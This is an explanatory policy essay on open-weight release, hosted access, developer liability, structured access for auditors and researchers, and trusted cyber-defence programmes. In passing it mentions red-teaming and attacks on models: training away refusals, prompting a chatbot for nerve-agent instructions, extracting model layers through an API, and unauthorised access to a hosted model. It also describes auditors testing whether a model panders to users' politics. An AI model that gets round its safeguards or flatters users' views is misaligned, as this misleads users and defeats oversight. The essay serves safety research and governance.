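Measuring each release only against the one before it can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten successive open models each raise the risk of a major attack by 10%, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, yet the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6). Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

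### How much misuse hosting would prevent

Suppose liability persuades a developer to host a model that it would otherwise have published. Some of the people who would have misused the open model will try the hosted one, and others will switch to another open model. The number of attacks prevented is

prevented = N × [1 − s × e − (1 − s) × g]

Here N is the number of successful attacks that the open model would have made possible, s is the share of attackers who switch to another open model, e is the share of those who still succeed, and g is the share of the rest who get past the host's safeguards. The table uses invented figures, with N = 100 attacks a year and g = 10%.

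| Other open models available | Attackers who switch | Switchers who still succeed | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None comparable | 0% | – | 90 |
| A weaker one | 60% | 50% | 66 |
| An equally good one | 90% | 100% | 9 |

Hosting prevents ten times as many attacks in the first case as in the last, even though the host's safeguards are equally good in both. The availability of substitutes matters far more than a modest improvement in filtering.

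The first case is usually temporary. If an equally good open model appears after five months, hosting prevents about 43 attacks in the first year instead of 90, and 9 in each later year. The delay can still be valuable, because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws that the open model would later help criminals exploit. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for this kind of preparation. If defenders don't use those months, most of the attacks happen anyway, only later.

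Liability prevents the most misuse when it restrains the developer of the best open model, but in late 2026 it seems more likely to restrain other developers. The leading open models in AISI's hacking tests came from Chinese companies, against which American claimants might struggle to enforce a judgment. If the threat of lawsuits led Meta to offer only hosted access to a model no better at hacking than Kimi K3, a criminal could download Kimi K3 instead. Few victims would be spared, and legitimate users would lose access to Meta's weights.

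How much hosting a model prevents misuse depends on the type of misuse. Open models that can make sexual images already exist, and Kapoor and colleagues expect people to keep misusing them whatever safeguards later models have. They consider it more feasible to act against the distribution of models adapted for this purpose, and against the images themselves. Hosting might prevent more misuse in biology. If every capable open model had been trained on well-filtered data, releasing a single unfiltered one would add a great deal of risk. Persuading its developer to host it instead would leave attackers without an equally good substitute.

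*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open models, on its own, moves the problem into "less visible and less governable spaces". It likens weights to encryption software, which spreads as easily as any other file, rather than to the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. It proposes shifting controls to hardware and holding commercial distributors of open models proportionately liable for foreseeable harm.

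The argument about visibility is strongest when a host tightens its rules and drives existing users away, because the host can no longer see what they do. It is weaker when a developer chooses hosting for a new model. The developer already can't see people who misuse open models on their own computers, and any who try the hosted model become easier to see.

Many displaced users run large open models through hosting companies, where their activity may still be observed. Kapoor and colleagues note that these companies know which models their customers are running and could cooperate with developers on monitoring. Tse and colleagues see download sites and the companies that deploy open models as the main places left for identity checks. Someone banned by OpenAI may therefore face further checks when renting access to Kimi K3, but could avoid them by running a smaller model on a laptop.

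## Whether liability leads to structured access

Fear of lawsuits might encourage structured access without anyone intending it. Liability may lead developers to host their models, and hosting lets them give different users different permissions, as many safety researchers want. This has partly happened. OpenAI and Anthropic now let vetted security teams use their models in ways they forbid to the public. They offer much less to researchers who want to examine the models themselves, and legal exposure is probably one reason.

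### Shevlane's proposal

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers arrange controlled, arm's-length use of their AI systems instead of distributing them. The developer has to prevent harmful use and stop users from escaping its restrictions by modifying or copying the system. A filter helps prevent harmful use, and keeping the weights on the developer's servers makes the restrictions harder to escape.

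An ordinary API does both to some extent, but it usually offers all paying customers much the same access. Structured access would depend on who the users are and what they need. A toxicology laboratory might get detailed answers about poisons that a school would not. Approved researchers might get deeper access than any customer, including the ability to inspect the model's internal workings.

Under the proposal, developers would therefore give some people more access as well as placing tighter restrictions on others, so a developer that only adds restrictions has not adopted it.

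### What researchers and auditors need

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers. They found that some had dropped projects for lack of access, such as studies of behaviour that only the most capable models show. They recommended that developers build a "research API" for sufficiently trusted researchers, with five features beyond ordinary prompting:

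- token probabilities, and control over how the model chooses among tokens
- fine-tuning
- information about the model's size and training
- old versions that stay available, so that others can repeat an experiment
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Researchers can use a family of models to find what caused a behaviour. If two models differ only in their safety training, for example, researchers can measure what that training changed.

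The access a researcher needs depends on the question, and even open weights do not answer every question.

| Question | Access needed | Do open weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model answer a dangerous request? | Prompts and outputs | Yes |
| How likely is it to reproduce a given page? | Token probabilities | Yes |
| What could it do if someone trained away its refusals? | Fine-tuning | Yes |
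| Does it hold information that its answers do not reveal? | Activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input | Yes |
| What did the developer's own tests find? | Internal test results | No |
| What did it learn from? | Training data | Rarely |

Most outside audits of leading models have relied on black-box access, in which the auditor can only send prompts and read the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that such audits can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because nobody can try every prompt. If one prompt in a million produces a dangerous answer, an auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1% chance of finding one. An auditor with full access can search far more efficiently by calculating which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to failing.

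Casper et al. describe an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics. With prompts alone, the auditor's only evidence against this is conversations in which the model did not pander. An auditor who can also see the model's activations can train a simple program to tell from them whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two groups differently, though not proof, since a better program might succeed.

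Auditors can also use the developer's internal test results to focus on what the developer has not checked. Without those results, two teams may spend weeks finding the same fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it is easy to arrange, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves in practice. Bucknall and Trager found in 2023 that prompting was enough for many evaluations at the time. But prompting alone would not have been enough for OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, which required retraining the model.

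A developer can give auditors deeper access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that it could run an auditor's programs on its own servers, let auditors develop their tests on a mock model first, or admit them to a secure room on its premises, much as nuclear facilities admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could also reduce the risk of theft through confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, which already protect secrets in financial audits.

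### Where the argument from liability fails

The claim that liability leads developers to host is already doubtful, since several legal rules favour open release and the law has seldom decided which option a developer chose. The claim that hosting makes structured access possible is sound, because nobody can give different users different access to a file that anyone may download. But a host also has to want to offer it, and legal exposure gives a host reasons to withhold exactly what researchers need:

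- Token probabilities let a publisher test cheaply whether the model has memorized its books.
- Internal access can help outsiders show that the model has a defect.
- Evaluation results can show that the developer knew about a danger.

Casper and his co-authors think developers have strong incentives to limit auditors' access unless the law requires more. The reasons they list include possible legal liability, leaks and damage to reputation.

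Developers may restrict access for reasons other than liability. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that they also worry about misuse and theft. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini used information from OpenAI's API to recover one layer from each of two small models for under $20. Such attacks justify caution with token probabilities, but they are a weak reason to withhold safety test results from an auditor who has promised confidentiality, because those results would seldom help anyone copy a model. Fear of embarrassment or lawsuits explains that secrecy better.

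A developer that considers admitting an auditor can compare what it might gain and lose:

gain = c × (h − e) − k

Suppose an auditor has a 30% chance of finding a serious fault in a developer's model. Fixing the fault would avoid $15m in future claims, but the auditor's report would support past claims and add $20m to their cost. Providing access costs $1m. The developer would expect to lose $2.5m by admitting the auditor, even though the audit might prevent many injuries. If claimants could not use the report, the developer would expect to gain $3.5m.

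If liability leads a developer to host a model that it would otherwise have published, researchers also lose access unless the developer gives it back in another form. Anyone with enough hardware can inspect every layer of Llama 3.1 405B without asking Meta, but nobody outside Meta can do this with Muse Wonder unless the company allows it. The loss affects research on other companies' models too. Casper and his co-authors report that researchers worked out several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model first.

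### Who gets trusted access now

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since 10 August (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026)). Approved users get fewer refusals when they test software or analyse malicious code.

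In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give a small group of defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

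Since October, security teams have also been able to apply for Mythos models through a wider scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Blue | Defense Access |
| Organisations only | Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Red Team Access (up to 75 users) and Specialized Access (up to 25) |
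| What the company checks | Identity, intended use and trustworthiness; individuals also need a physical security key | Identity, security work and account security; higher tiers also need background checks and evidence of expertise |
| What stays closed | Blue users get standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and no tier removes every refusal | Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay on, and activities such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks remain forbidden |

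Both companies require a separate arrangement before a customer can use this access to serve its own clients. Anthropic also offers some of the benefits without letting users prompt the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a customer can have Mythos scan its code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot ask it to write an attack. This is close to what Shevlane proposed, because the access is tailored to the use as well as the user.

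These programmes serve people who use the models for security work. Neither company lists token probabilities, activations or internal test results among the benefits. Legal exposure may help explain why. A bank that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own software pays for the service and produces no evidence against Anthropic, but an auditor who finds a flaw in Mythos might produce such evidence.

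Academic programmes mostly offer researchers more use rather than deeper access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes, including some run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Six gave researchers credits, and two gave them accounts on a shared subscription.

### When a trusted user leaks or misuses a model

Products liability often would not apply if a developer gave a trusted tester a private copy, so a victim would probably have to prove negligence. American courts recognise negligent entrustment, which can make people liable for lending a car to someone they know drives dangerously. A victim could similarly argue that a developer should not have given a hacking model to a firm whose application for access contained obvious warning signs.

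Careful checks would help the developer answer that claim, but like monitoring, they also give the developer knowledge that a claimant can use against it. The developer would know which accounts had access to the model, so the misuse would be easier to trace than with open weights.

Contracts can pass much of the cost to the trusted user. OpenAI's terms for organisations that join Trusted Access for Cyber make the customer responsible for everything that happens through its approved accounts. If someone uses those accounts in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, including legal fees. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. The only exception is for government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to this.

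A customer's promise to cover a developer's legal losses is worth only as much as the customer can pay. If a security firm with $200,000 in assets let a criminal use its account and a court ordered OpenAI to pay $50 million, OpenAI would have to pay almost all of it itself. A developer worried about liability therefore has a reason to prefer large, wealthy customers, even if a small firm is equally careful.

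Unauthorised access to a hosted model is less serious than a leak of its weights, because the host can close the accounts involved. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online forum reportedly gained unauthorised access to it (Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026)). In February 2023, by contrast, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had put them online for anyone to download.

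The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If 100 laboratories each independently have a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). A developer that wants to help many researchers therefore has good reason to let them run experiments on its servers instead of sending them copies.

### What researchers risk

Some safety research looks like misuse. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent has to ask it, and may break the terms of service by doing so. The developer can sue for breach of contract or close the account, which may end the project.

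The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law, adds to the uncertainty. It forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A prompt that tricks a model into answering probably does not break this rule, because it gives the researcher no access to the weights or other protected files. Getting round an account ban or a technical lock is riskier. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so 1,000 acts could cost up to $2.5m. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI. It thought researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, not from this law.

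The other law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing. It is also unclear whether the policy covers research on racial bias rather than security. A researcher who runs open weights on a university computer avoids most of these problems because they don't need an account or access to the developer's server.

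Even invited researchers may not know who is responsible if something goes wrong. Lavinda had an AI model code the public terms of the ten academic programmes twice. The model found no statement about liability in five programmes' terms on one pass and in seven on the other. The study is small, and the passes disagreed partly over whether managing an account implies liability for its use, but a university lawyer would face the same ambiguity. Lavinda also asked a US university to approve a 25-seat workspace that an AI company had already awarded. Eighteen days later, the request had generated an automatic ticket, but the university had not made a decision.

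### Four ways to improve access

**Research safe harbours** would protect people who test models in good faith. In 2024 a group led by the AI researcher Shayne Longpre proposed that developers promise not to sue these researchers or close their accounts. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) similarly recommends safe-harbour policies and faster appeals for researchers a company has blocked. This is the easiest remedy to adopt and would probably help quickly. But it only protects researchers' use of the access they already have, so a developer could adopt it and still reveal nothing about a model's internals.

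**Liability limits tied to verified safeguards** would give developers a reason to strengthen their safeguards. A law could cap damages for a developer if an independent auditor had tested its safeguards and found them adequate. An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their models.

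If black-box tests were enough to earn the liability cap, developers would have no reason to offer auditors more access, and victims would lose compensation in exchange for weak evidence. Casper and his co-authors warn that poor audits can create false trust. The cap should therefore require deep access, and auditors should not depend on the developer for future work. The cap should also lapse if the developer hid a known fault from the auditors.

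Mandatory access for auditors would not depend on the developer's calculation. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, developers of models with systemic risk should give outside evaluators adequate resources. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides these resources into access to the model, information about it and time. A binding rule should specify all three, since an auditor with full access but only two days may learn less than one who can only prompt the model but has two months.

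A mandate also needs security rules. RUSI, a British defence think tank, offers a matrix for weighing the risks of different kinds of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Casper and his co-authors suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer believes a request would let an auditor reconstruct the model.

**Staged release of weights** would give outsiders the fullest access to the model itself, but later. A developer might host a model first, then share the weights with a few laboratories, and publish them once tests showed that the added risk was small. Özcan and colleagues want each step towards openness to depend on demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. Staged release suits models that rivals will soon match anyway, but it works badly for the most dangerous ones because one leak can make a limited release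 public.

Mandatory access combined with a research safe harbour seems the best choice for hosted models. The mandate would require developers to give access to what they have most reason to hide, and the safe harbour would protect researchers whom regulators had not invited.

### Who chooses the users

Under any form of structured access, someone decides who gets access, and at present that is mostly the developer. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain why it failed, and Daybreak is not available in every region. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A company could use such powers to exclude a critic or a competitor, and the applicant would have little chance of proving it.

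Even an honest developer will sometimes make bad choices about who gets access. Solaiman and colleagues point out that selecting people by priority fields of expertise can exclude contributions that nobody foresaw. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) asks how structured access could avoid deepening inequalities between research institutions. A well-known university with its own lawyers can handle a long application and an unlimited promise to cover a developer's costs, but a small college or a researcher in Nairobi probably can't.

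Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners at the time. The newer programme is much easier to join and has a two-day target for Defense Access decisions. But the companies that joined first had months to fix their software with a tool their smaller competitors lacked.

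Developers would have the greatest advantage. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay addressed to the AI safety community, raises the concern that employees of leading companies will have much better models than outside researchers and auditors do. Those outsiders would then be checking the most capable systems with weaker tools than the companies' employees have.

Legal rules can add to this concentration. Suppose a liability cap requires a verification programme that costs $5m a year. That is 0.5% of revenue for a company earning $1bn, but half the revenue of one earning $10m. Lighter duties for small developers would be fairer, although a small developer can also produce a dangerous model. Public funding for shared auditors would reduce the cost without lowering the standard.

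A public body could also take over choosing the researchers, as Mozilla suggests in its call for an independently mediated access programme. The EU already does something similar for social media under the Digital Services Act. Researchers who want internal data from the largest platforms apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify and then requests the data from the company.

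But governments have their own interests. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates access for governments, independent evaluators and cyber-defenders, because each group wants it for a different purpose. One authority may not serve all three fairly. Anthropic already reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. After the export order of June 2026, the company first restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved, so defenders elsewhere had to wait even if they had passed Anthropic's own checks.
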